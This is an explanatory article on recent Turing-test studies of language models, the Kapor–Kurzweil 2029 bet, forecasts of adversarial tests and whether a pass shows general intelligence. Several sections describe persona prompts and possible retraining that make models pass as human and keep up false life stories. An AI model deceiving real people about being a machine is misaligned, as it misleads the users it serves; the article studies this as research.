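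Interrogators who judged by language did worse than chance. Sixteen of them treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 of their interim judgements. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One interrogator asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player advised buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, advised worrying less about what others think. The interrogator judged the casual writer to be human, but it was the model. Questions about personal memories and tastes worked better, as did questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models.

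This result calls for caution for two reasons. With only 33 decided games, the true rate of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 65%, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model how long the human's answer was and asked it to match that length, which removed a clue that interrogators would have in an ordinary conversation.

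### Three pass marks

Whether these machines passed depends partly on how often judges must be wrong. Three thresholds are in use: 30%, from Turing's forecast; 50%, the rate expected from guessing; and 57%, the rate at which men passed as women in Christchurch.

| System and test | Wrong verdicts | 30% mark | 50% mark | 57% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 contest | 33% | above | below | below |
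| ELIZA, 5 minutes | 23% | below | below | below |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt, 5 minutes | 21% | below | below | below |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt, 5 minutes | 36% | above | below | below |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt, 5 minutes | 73% | above | above | above |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt, 5 minutes | 56% | above | above | just below |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt, 15 minutes | 56% | above | above | just below |
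| GPT-5, persona prompt, 15 minutes | 59% | above | above | just above |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit | 3% | below | below | below |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish, no time limit (decided games) | 48% | above | just below | below |

The 30% mark is useful for checking Turing's forecast, but it is too low to show much else. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt passed the mark even though interrogators correctly identified it as the machine in almost two out of three games. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA came within three points of the mark.

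The other two marks, 50% and 57%, are nearly equivalent in practice. The 57% comes from only 37 games, and the men's true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. Temtsin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not differ significantly from 50%, so they don't recommend either mark on statistical grounds. They prefer the man-and-woman game because it is closer to what Turing wrote. LLaMA's narrow miss and GPT-5's narrow success at the 57% mark are therefore both ties. GPT-4.5 comfortably exceeds both marks and GPT-4-Turbo falls short of every mark, so the choice of mark cannot explain why the two groups of researchers disagree.

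The 57% is also hard to apply to the American tests, because Turing's comparison makes sense only if similar interrogators play both games, and nobody knows how often men would have fooled the San Diego students. Temtsin and colleagues ran both games at one university, but with an old model. So language models have passed a three-party test of up to fifteen minutes with ordinary interrogators, when given a suitable persona. None of these experiments has shown a model passing by Turing's own comparison, and the one failure by that comparison is evidence only about GPT-4-Turbo with a particular prompt.

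### Why the results clash

Time is probably the weakest explanation, although Temtsin and colleagues favour it. Half of their games against the computer ended within 12 minutes. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted 15, so their interrogators had more time than most of those in Christchurch and still did no better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the verdict was right, although they could hardly have detected one in the computer games, where only one verdict was wrong. The Finnish games, which also had no time limit, lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Those lengths overstate how thorough the questioning was, because every participant was answering questions as well as asking them, and the average interrogator asked only about five.

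The persona prompt seems to explain most of the difference between the two groups of students. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games with the persona prompt and 28% with the plain one, while GPT-4o, an older model, won 17% with the plain prompt. In Christchurch, GPT-4-Turbo won 3%. Of the 66-point gap between the highest and lowest rates, the persona accounts for 41 points, the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 11, and everything else for 14. This split is rough, since a persona may help one model more than another.

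Temtsin and colleagues did give GPT-4-Turbo a persona of sorts. They told it to be a student at the University of Canterbury with a name that could belong to a man or a woman, and to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and no needless punctuation. Formal sentences with deliberate mistakes are an unusual way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang instead, and interrogators in both San Diego and Finland relied heavily on style. Temtsin and colleagues also told the model to wait before answering, as if it were thinking and typing, but a language model cannot delay its own reply. Unless the software added a pause, the speed of the answers may have been enough to expose it.

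The model's age matters too. Temtsin and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo as state of the art, but OpenAI released it in 2023, and the researchers chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They review another three-party test in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games lasting seven minutes, so models of that generation seem to have done badly in this format more than once. But GPT-4 with a good persona seemed human in 54% of the five-minute two-party games, so an old model could evidently do fairly well in an easier format with better instructions. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, but GPT-5's 59% makes that hard to believe without a new test.

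The setting could account for some of the remaining 14 points. The Christchurch interrogators practised beforehand and worked in a quiet room, whereas people who take part online may be answering the phone or watching television. The Christchurch interrogators also came from the same university as the human players. But the San Diego students also shared a campus with the human players, and GPT-4.5 with a persona still won 69% of its games there, not far below its 76% among the Prolific workers. LLaMA's rates differed more, at 45% among the students and 65% among the Prolific workers.

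Repeating the Christchurch procedure with a recent model and a casual persona could settle most of this. The Finnish test comes closest, because it combined a newer model with a casual persona and no time limit, and its interrogators did no better than chance. This suggests that the prompt and the model matter more than the time limit.

### Could better judges tell the difference?

Interrogators may fail to identify a machine because it writes just like a person or because they overlook the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations separately. The researchers gave people and GPT models short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, and collected their written answers to questions about the stories. Then 3,824 human judges each read a story with two answers, one by a person and one by a model, and had to say which was which.

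The judges did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but found GPT-5's answers clearly harder to recognise. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to tell the answers apart by features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It was right about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so the text contained differences that most people used poorly. GPT-5 did better than the human judges at the same task.

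Nobody could ask a follow-up question, as they could in a conversation. The revealing features are also easy to disguise. A persona prompt that asks for short replies with occasional typos removes several of them, so a judge who learned to rely on punctuation might be good at spotting an undisguised chatbot but bad at spotting one with a persona.

AI judges can do very badly when they interview one hidden player at a time. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that researchers at Université Paris Cité let seven language models, all versions from about mid-2025 or earlier, ask up to ten questions. The judges recognised three of 49 machines that had only minimal instructions to act human, and none of those with a detailed persona. They called nearly everyone human, which is why they also identified 123 of 140 real people correctly. Zhao's judges could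 not make that mistake, because they always had two answers to compare and knew that one came from a machine. This probably explains much of the contrast with GPT-5's good performance, although GPT-5 was also a newer judge and faced no personas.

People are still better than AI judges at telling human speech from machine speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, people classified about 73% of the recordings correctly. Nine AI judges averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

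Nobody yet knows how well a skilled human interrogator would do in the text game. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and they did not tell their interrogators after each round whether they had been right. They propose experiments with experts, rewards and practice. Their data give some reason to expect an improvement, because few people thought of trying the strategies that worked best.

### Newer models and other formats

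ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model named in any of these live text tests. More recent models may do better, but a more capable model is not necessarily better at passing as human. GPT-5 won a smaller share of its games than GPT-4.5, though its conversations were longer, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt did no better than a program from the 1960s.

Researchers have begun to vary the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, with all of them acting as both players and judges. The people sometimes mistook models for humans, and also made unexpected mistakes about one another. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges. The six tasks included conversation, describing pictures, associating words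 and estimating colours, and the title implies that a gap remains. The company Tavus claims that 48% of the people who spoke to its video model Griffin took it for a person, according to the Bulgarian news report *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек*.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder in another way, by asking a machine to imitate a specific person. They built a system from ten years of private messages by one member of their team, and had 20 of that person's friends and colleagues act as interrogators. An interrogator discussed a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, with two players who both claimed to be the team member. The set topic prevented questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", which would have exposed the machine immediately.

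When the real person played against the machine, interrogators chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend and the machine both imitated the absent team member, interrogators preferred the machine in 7 of 10. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that either result could be due to chance. Interrogators might get 13 out of 20 by guessing, but they might also get it if they could recognise their friend two times out of three.

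## When are the longer and harder versions expected to be passed?

No experiment so far has had skilled judges test a language model for hours at a time, but a bet made in 2002 should lead to such a test before the end of 2029. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by then, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

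### Why the two men disagreed

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, because both depend on recalling facts. But he expected it to fail in free conversation. People have bodies, perceive their surroundings, feel emotions that shape what they can think, and reflect on themselves. Their memories and identities grow out of these experiences. Kapor argued that a machine without these experiences could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

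Kapor's most specific argument was about learning. Kurzweil planned to educate the machine partly by having it read scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn this way is tacit, so they can't put it into words and no book contains it. He compared a machine educated from books to an idiot savant, whom a judge would easily tell from an ordinary person.

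Kurzweil estimated that hardware matching the brain would need to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second, and he expected conventional silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. For the software, he relied on reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region processes information and rebuilding it in a machine. He wrote that scientists had already done this for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within 20 to 25 years they would be able to send blood-cell-sized scanners through the capillaries to record the connections between neurons. He thought the brain's initial design was simple enough to copy, since the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information.

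Kurzweil's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) calls the point about experience Kapor's most compelling, and answers that machines would also learn by dealing with people. They would have real or virtual bodies, and they would not need to be conscious, because the test measures only performance. Kurzweil also argued that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the next thirty years would be worth 140 years at the 2002 rate. That figure is generous because it credits each decade with the speed reached at its end (20 + 40 + 80). If the rate doubles smoothly, the thirty years are worth about 101.

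Neither man foresaw how machines would learn to hold a conversation. Kurzweil was right about the hardware, since the fastest supercomputers exceeded his figure by 2013. But the language models that have fooled interrogators do not copy brain regions. Kurzweil did expect machines to read all of human literature and millions of websites, but only after they had mastered basic language skills, whereas language models acquired those skills by reading.

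Results from short Turing tests count against Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, because questions about human experience were among the least useful an interrogator could ask. People have evidently written down more of their experience than he supposed. However, he had in mind a determined judge with plenty of time, so five minutes of small talk hardly tests his claim.

### How a machine would win the bet

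In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules after consulting Kapor. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, will choose a third member and run the test as a committee. The committee will appoint three judges and three human players, called foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge will interview the machine and each foil by text message for two hours, a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. The players may make up their life stories.

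The machine then has to succeed in two ways. Each judge says of every player whether it is a human or a machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the machine human. Each judge also ranks the four players from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. In this invented example, the machine gets through the ranking:

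| Player | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The machine succeeds here because it ties with two foils, even though one judge thought it the least human of the four. Because ties count in its favour, a machine that the judges could not tell from a person would pass the ranking somewhat more than half the time. The ranking also limits the effect of judges who are too trusting. A judge who called all four players human would help the machine in the vote, but would still have to rank it against real people.

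Some of the rules favour the machine. Judges must be human, which the rules define as having intelligence that no machine has enhanced, including an external computer. On a strict reading, a judge could not run the answers through detection software, although a simple statistical model recognised GPT-5's written answers far better than most people did. The committee may also choose any judges it likes, so they need not be experts, though Kapor's side will presumably want experts.

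Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil appears to have conceded the bet. Its page on the Long Bets website showed no result in April 2026, and Long Now does not appear to have set a date for a test. We can infer little about the machines from this, because the rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil or a committee member who wants an earlier one has to find the money for it.

Kapor and Kurzweil have both rejected easier tests. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that when Eugene Goostman made the news that year, Long Now asked on Twitter whether its success was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor answered "Not at all". Kurzweil also found the program lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that a valid test "goes for hours, not just a few minutes". He first predicted in 1999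 that a machine would pass by 2029, a separate forecast from that of a singularity in 2045. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still held to his date for a pass and thought it might even be conservative.

### From five minutes to two hours

Suppose that the machine fools each judge with probability *p*, and that the judges decide independently. It fools all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Its chance of winning the human-or-machine vote is the sum of these:

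3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 82% when *p* is 0.73, so a majority vote magnifies an advantage. The chance of winning the bet is lower, because the machine must also pass the ranking.

The rules call for at least three trials in a session but contain nothing about how to combine them. The committee's choice could matter as much as the quality of the machine, as these figures for the human-or-machine vote show:

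| Chance of fooling one judge | Wins one trial | Wins all three trials | Wins at least two of three | Wins at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 73% | 82% | 55% | 92% | 99% |

Real judges would not be fully independent, since they would question the same machine and might notice the same flaw. If all three always agreed, the chance of winning a trial would be *p*, which is 73% rather than 82% in the bottom row.

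GPT-4.5's win rate of 0.73 in the five-minute games can't be used as *p* for the bet, even if the conversations were equally long. A machine could win those games because the real person made a poor impression, whereas a judge in the bet gives a separate verdict on each player and can call them all human or suspect several.

They also differ greatly in length. Five minutes divided between two players leaves about two and a half minutes each, while the bet allows two hours each, 48 times as long. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of giving itself away in any minute of questioning. It goes undetected for five minutes about 90% of the time, but for two hours only 9% of the time (0.98¹²⁰). With *p* at 0.09, the formula gives it a 2% chance of winning a trial. This estimate is probably too low, because a machine that gets through the first half hour has shown that it can handle many of the judge's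 tactics, and its risk per minute may fall. Still, a machine that does very well for five minutes could have almost no chance over two hours.

The judges would be different too. A committee that includes Kapor is likely to pick judges who know the tactics that worked best in the short games, and human foils who know what a machine can't easily imitate.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, which collects its users' probabilities and dates, and Manifold, where users bet with play money, both publish running forecasts of tests like this. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and in October 2025 their forecast stood at 85%. On Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. Part of the gap may arise because Manifold will pay out only if Long Now declares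 Kurzweil the winner, so its traders have to consider whether a test takes place and whether anyone enters a suitable machine.

Matthew Barnett also wrote a question about a more demanding test, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Its title contains three conditions:

- **Long:** the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
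- **Informed:** all the judges and human players have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the human players do their best to show that they are human.

The pass mark is low for such a hard test. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human players. With five human players, half the judges need only rank the machine above one of them. The machine could therefore pass even if expert judges ranked it last half the time, three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing. Under the rules of the bet, two out of three judges would have to call the machine human.

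Two other Metaculus questions include a Turing test among several conditions for AGI. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass the kind of test that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and to succeed at some exams and a video game. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a two-hour adversarial test in which the players can also send pictures and sound. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists some of the harder question's other conditions, such as assembling a complicated model of a Ferrari and averaging at least 90% on a large set of exam questions.

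| Milestone | Date of the forecast | Median forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial test | 22 February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | Metaculus |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | 19 September 2025 | 11 April 2029 | Metaculus |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | 17 October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | Metaculus |
| Weakly general AI | 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony |
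| Weakly general AI | 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Weakly general AI | After 20 June 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |
| General AI | 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| General AI | 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| General AI | After 20 June 2026 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The exact date of the latest AGI forecasts is uncertain, but they must be more recent than the June figure because the number of comments on the weakly general AI question had risen from 617 to 682. On both AGI questions, forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier again. Either change could reflect opinions about robots or exams as easily as opinions about the Turing test. The forecasts for the adversarial test and the bet are about a year old, so they don't account for any model released in 2026.

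Forecasts vary widely around all these medians. In February 2025, the middle half of the forecasts for the adversarial test ran from May 2026 to August 2033.

Manifold's traders appear to have become much more pessimistic. In its *AGI When?* market, they predict the year in which an AI system capable of passing a high-quality adversarial test will exist. The expected year moved from 2034 in May 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. This figure is an average, and traders treat the market's last year as covering everything later, so it can differ widely from the median. If they gave a 60% chance to 2029 and 40% to 2049, the median would be 2029 but the average would be 2037. This can't fully explain an average as late as 2046, however. With the last year at about 2050, that average leaves at most about a one-in-five chance of such a system by 2029. That is hard to reconcile with the 85% on Metaculus or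 with Manifold's own 60% for the bet a year earlier. A play-money market about an event decades away may be badly priced.

### Why the dates could slip while the models improved

Metaculus' median date for the adversarial test became about five months later between February and October 2025, although GPT-4.5 beat real people in the five-minute game during that time. This could have happened without forecasters losing any confidence in the machines, because anyone who gives an early pass some chance has to discard that chance as the early dates go by. If forecasters had put a 5% chance on a pass in those eight months, the old 52.5th percentile would become the new median once the months had gone by without one. Interpolating between the February figures suggests that this alone would delay the median by five to six months.

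The forecasters probably had to discard more than 5%. In February they gave a 25% chance of a pass by May 2026, or about 13% for the first eight months if spread evenly. Discarding that much would have delayed the median by over a year. The actual delay was shorter, which suggests that they had become slightly more optimistic about the remaining years.

A more practical obstacle is that somebody has to run the test. Barnett's version needs experts to act as judges and human players for hours, and no prize or product depends on the result. A trader commenting on Manifold doubted that anyone had planned such a test, and thought Kapor or Kurzweil would more likely concede without one. Metaculus closed its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous", without settling on a date, because the contest no longer takes place. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet is less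 likely to end this way because its rules provide for a final session.

Someone also has to supply a machine that will pretend to be a person. Companies sell their models as helpful assistants and have little reason to train them to keep up a false life story for two hours, but the persona prompts in the short games produced a good disguise without any special training. Kurzweil can also choose any computer, including one that its owners have retrained for the test. Another Manifold trader therefore went too far in predicting that no one would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so that Kurzweil should lose even if machines become clever enough. It is still uncertain whether anyone will spend the money on retraining, and whether a prompt that works for fifteen minutes will work for two hours.

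One part of the test may be harder for more capable models, because they have more knowledge to hide. Kurzweil described a similar difficulty in 2002. He argued that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, because a false life history is harder to defend than a real one.

Kapor could therefore win because the machine knew too much. The Manifold traders disagreed about whether such a win would respect the spirit of the bet. One recalled a suggestion that it would not, and replied that Kapor's essay was about how hard it is to imitate a human exactly. The essay partly supports both sides. Kapor expected judges to recognise an idiot savant, but he also wrote that the problem was what the computer "does not know and cannot know". If a judge exposed the machine because it knew too much chemistry, Kapor would win under the rules, though not for the reason he gave.

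### What such a date would measure

A machine will pass a long test only once it has the ability, somebody has disguised it well enough as a human, and somebody runs the test. If these happen in 2027, 2030 and 2031, the machine passes in 2031, four years after it became able to. A forecast of when a machine will pass therefore gives the latest date by which the ability will exist, but little information about the earliest. A delay may have nothing to do with the machine.

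*AGI When?* is meant to avoid part of this problem, because it is about when a capable system will exist, not when it will take the test. But it is hard to see how Manifold could establish that a system can pass unless someone gives it this test or a similar one. The wording also doesn't separate intelligence from skill at deception. According to the description, the machine will need knowledge of the world, common sense, human-level reasoning and great skill at deception. A machine that lacked only the last would fail, and the result would look the same as if it could not reason.

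The question matters most to people who use these forecasts to predict the effects of AI. Judges might still recognise machines long after those machines had transformed the economy. A machine could also pass the test but have little economic effect, for instance because it cost more than the people it might replace. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes a proposal in the journal *Science* to stop judging AI by how well it imitates, matches or replaces people. According to the proposal, the old focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI, long after researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark.

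Under Metaculus' general AI question, for example, a system could assemble the model Ferrari and get top marks in every exam, but it would not count until someone had also got it to pose as a person for two hours.

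## Does passing the test show that a machine has general intelligence?

Language models have passed a short version of Turing's test. Whether this is evidence of general intelligence, as the popular story claims, depends on how much an interrogator can learn by asking questions.

### The case for conversation

A conversation can cover any subject. In his 1950 article, Turing imagines an examiner questioning a witness about a sonnet that compares somebody to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use oral exams like this to find out whether a pupil understands something or has merely memorised it.

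Turing also argued that fairness requires judging machines by the same standard as people. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do. Someone who credits a person with intelligence but denies it to a machine that answers just as well needs another reason for doing so. Jones and Bergen add that most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of narrow questions, so a model may score well because it has memorised answers or found shortcuts. A human interrogator can invent new questions and probe any weakness.

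With unlimited time, an interrogator could examine a machine on nearly everything people know. But the machine only has to match the human player, so even a long and searching test against an ordinary person demands only ordinary competence. If that person can't prove a theorem, the machine can safely decline to prove it too, just as Turing's witness declined to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge.

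### Are the judges too easy to fool?

In October 2025, researchers met at the Royal Society in London to mark the article's 75th anniversary and agreed that it was time to retire the test, Communications of the ACM reported. Their main reason was that people are too easily fooled. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Others pointed to the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to see understanding in a simple program. Some users of ELIZA, a 1960s program, asked for time alone with it to discuss their private problems, and Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled how much such reactions had shocked its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that people are fooled by language models in the same way, and that society is betting heavily on AGI being close partly because these models arguably pass the test.

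The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust everyday impressions of chatbots, but it is a weaker objection to a three-party test. Weizenbaum's users weren't trying to expose a machine and had no human player to compare it with. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were trying to tell the machine from a human player, and they mostly recognised ELIZA, so gullibility can't explain GPT-4.5's success in the same format.

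Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. This objection would apply even if the judges were perfect. Two American philosophers had developed versions of it decades earlier.

John Searle (1980), who could not read Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he could send out answers that convinced Chinese speakers that someone inside knew the language. He would still understand none of it, so he concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, his complaint is that the test observes behaviour and doesn't measure understanding or consciousness. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that no single nerve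 cell in a Chinese speaker's brain knows Chinese either. The dispute has little bearing on the singularity, because a machine that made discoveries without understanding them would still speed up research.

Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass any test of that length, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the lines. This shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, though nobody could build the machine. Jones and Bergen allowed 300 characters per message. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible messages of that length, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that passes must therefore be able to compose replies it has never stored. Block's argument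 is more troubling for short games, because small talk often covers the same subjects and a model has read many similar exchanges.

### Does the test demand too much humanity?

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test was too hard in one respect. An interrogator could ask how well the invented word "Flugblogs" would suit a breakfast cereal, and compare the reply with answers already collected from a sample of people. Human answers depend on thousands of associations that people pick up without noticing. French thought that a machine without a human life would give itself away on such questions, however intelligent it was. He compared Turing to islanders who have seen only seagulls fly and decide that a thing can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, a test that aeroplanes would fail.

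Like Kapor, French seems to have underestimated how much a machine could learn about human life from text. But his point about seagulls still holds, and Jones and Bergen reach a similar conclusion. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 a machine would have failed to seem human mainly because it lacked intelligence. Now that computers are good at chess and mathematics, interrogators look for personality and style.

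Interrogators' expectations of people and machines can also change quickly. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who was once one of the human participants in a Turing test contest. He predicted that the year to watch would be the one after the first pass, when people would come back "more human than ever". A model that passed in 2025 might fail a few years later without becoming less intelligent.

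### What the scores track

The San Diego results suggest that scores do not always follow intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning power. GPT-4o with a plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o was far more capable and could write computer programs.

A high score does require some ability. ELIZA couldn't follow a persona prompt, let alone stay in character while answering unexpected questions. A model's best score, using the best available persona prompt, is therefore evidence that it can converse fluently and flexibly. Conversing this well is a considerable achievement, but it is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

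Temtsin and colleagues reject calls to retire the test. They argue that nobody can legitimately dismiss it until someone has followed Turing's instructions, and they expect it to remain central to assessing machine intelligence for years. Their interrogators almost always recognised GPT-4-Turbo, so people could evidently still tell at least one language model from a person. This is a good answer to Hall, who thought people too easy to fool, but it doesn't answer Dillon, because a test can separate machines from people without separating intelligent machines from unintelligent ones. Temtsin and colleagues also cite ELIZA's victory over modern chatbots as an example of how the test could track progress in AI. But if the test ranks a program from the 1960s above a modern language model, it is a poor measure of progress in anything except imitation.

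They also suggest that the test could help decide commercial and legal disputes about whether a system is an AGI. A company that stood to lose money if its model counted as an AGI could easily abuse this by instructing the model to admit that it was a machine.

### The claim that human-level AI already exists

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Its authors, all at the University of California San Diego, are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

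They do not rely on the Turing test alone. According to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then look for evidence at three levels:

- the Turing-test level, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert level, which includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning;
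- the superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the best current models meet the first two. Few humans reach the third, so they don't require it.

In most of their replies to objections, they ask critics to apply the same standard to people. Critics object that language models confidently state falsehoods and that no model can do everything, but people have false memories and biases, and no individual human can do everything either. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people did not think him less intelligent for it.

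The Hawking example shows only that intelligence can survive the loss of movement. Hawking grew up able to walk and handle things, so his case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body. A chapter of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives one reason to doubt that it can. It argues that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume their readers share, so a machine that only reads cannot learn how to act in the world. The chapter concedes, though, that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

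The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" and not a single thing, so the answer to this question may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems correct, and it limits what follows from the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues don't count autonomy as part of intelligence, and they place revolutionary discoveries at the superhuman level. An AI system might need both autonomy and the ability to make such discoveries to take over AI research. AGI in their sense could therefore arrive before machines are ready to improve themselves, so its arrival is weaker evidence of a coming singularity than it would be under a stricter definition.

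An often-quoted survey appears to contradict them. According to The Decoder, the association surveyed 475 people, 67% of them from academia, alongside its report. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

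But the question was about what scaling up current approaches of all kinds, not only language models, would achieve. It didn't cover whether any existing system already qualified. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years through new methods. The survey was finished by the spring of 2025, so respondents hadn't seen the later models that Chen and colleagues could consider. Respondents could also choose which subjects to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on AI with bodies, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

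### Passing the test and automating research

A machine can pass a short Turing test without being able to do the research that an intelligence explosion requires. For example, LLaMA-3.1-405B, when given a persona, did as well as real people in fifteen-minute tests. Meta had released the model for anyone to download in 2024, so a laboratory with enough computers could have run thousands of copies to do AI research, but no laboratory was able to replace its researchers this way.

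Skill at the game carries over badly to research because a plausible answer in the game is as good as a correct one, and ignorance can even help. In research, a convincing description doesn't keep an experiment from failing. Research projects also take weeks or months, so small errors can accumulate.

A harder version of the test could require research ability. For example, the human player could be an AI researcher, and the interrogator could give both players a six-month project and check the results. A machine that passed would have shown that it could do the research. But the evidence would be the finished project, which an interrogator could assess just as well if the machine made no attempt to seem human.

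Passing isn't necessary for an intelligence explosion either. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without a prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting it was an AI. A company could train a system to do all its research and also never to deny being a machine. That system would fail every Turing test but could still start an intelligence explosion. If Kapor wins his bet in 2029, that won't be a good reason to think an explosion is far away.

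### What a pass is still worth

How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often machines without general intelligence would also pass. Suppose someone gives a new system a 30% chance of being generally intelligent. If 80% of generally intelligent systems and 60% of other systems would pass a short test, a pass raises that chance only to 36%. If the figures for a long test with expert judges were 60% and 5%, a pass would raise it to 84%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the long test would be much better evidence, even though a larger share of generally intelligent machines would fail it.

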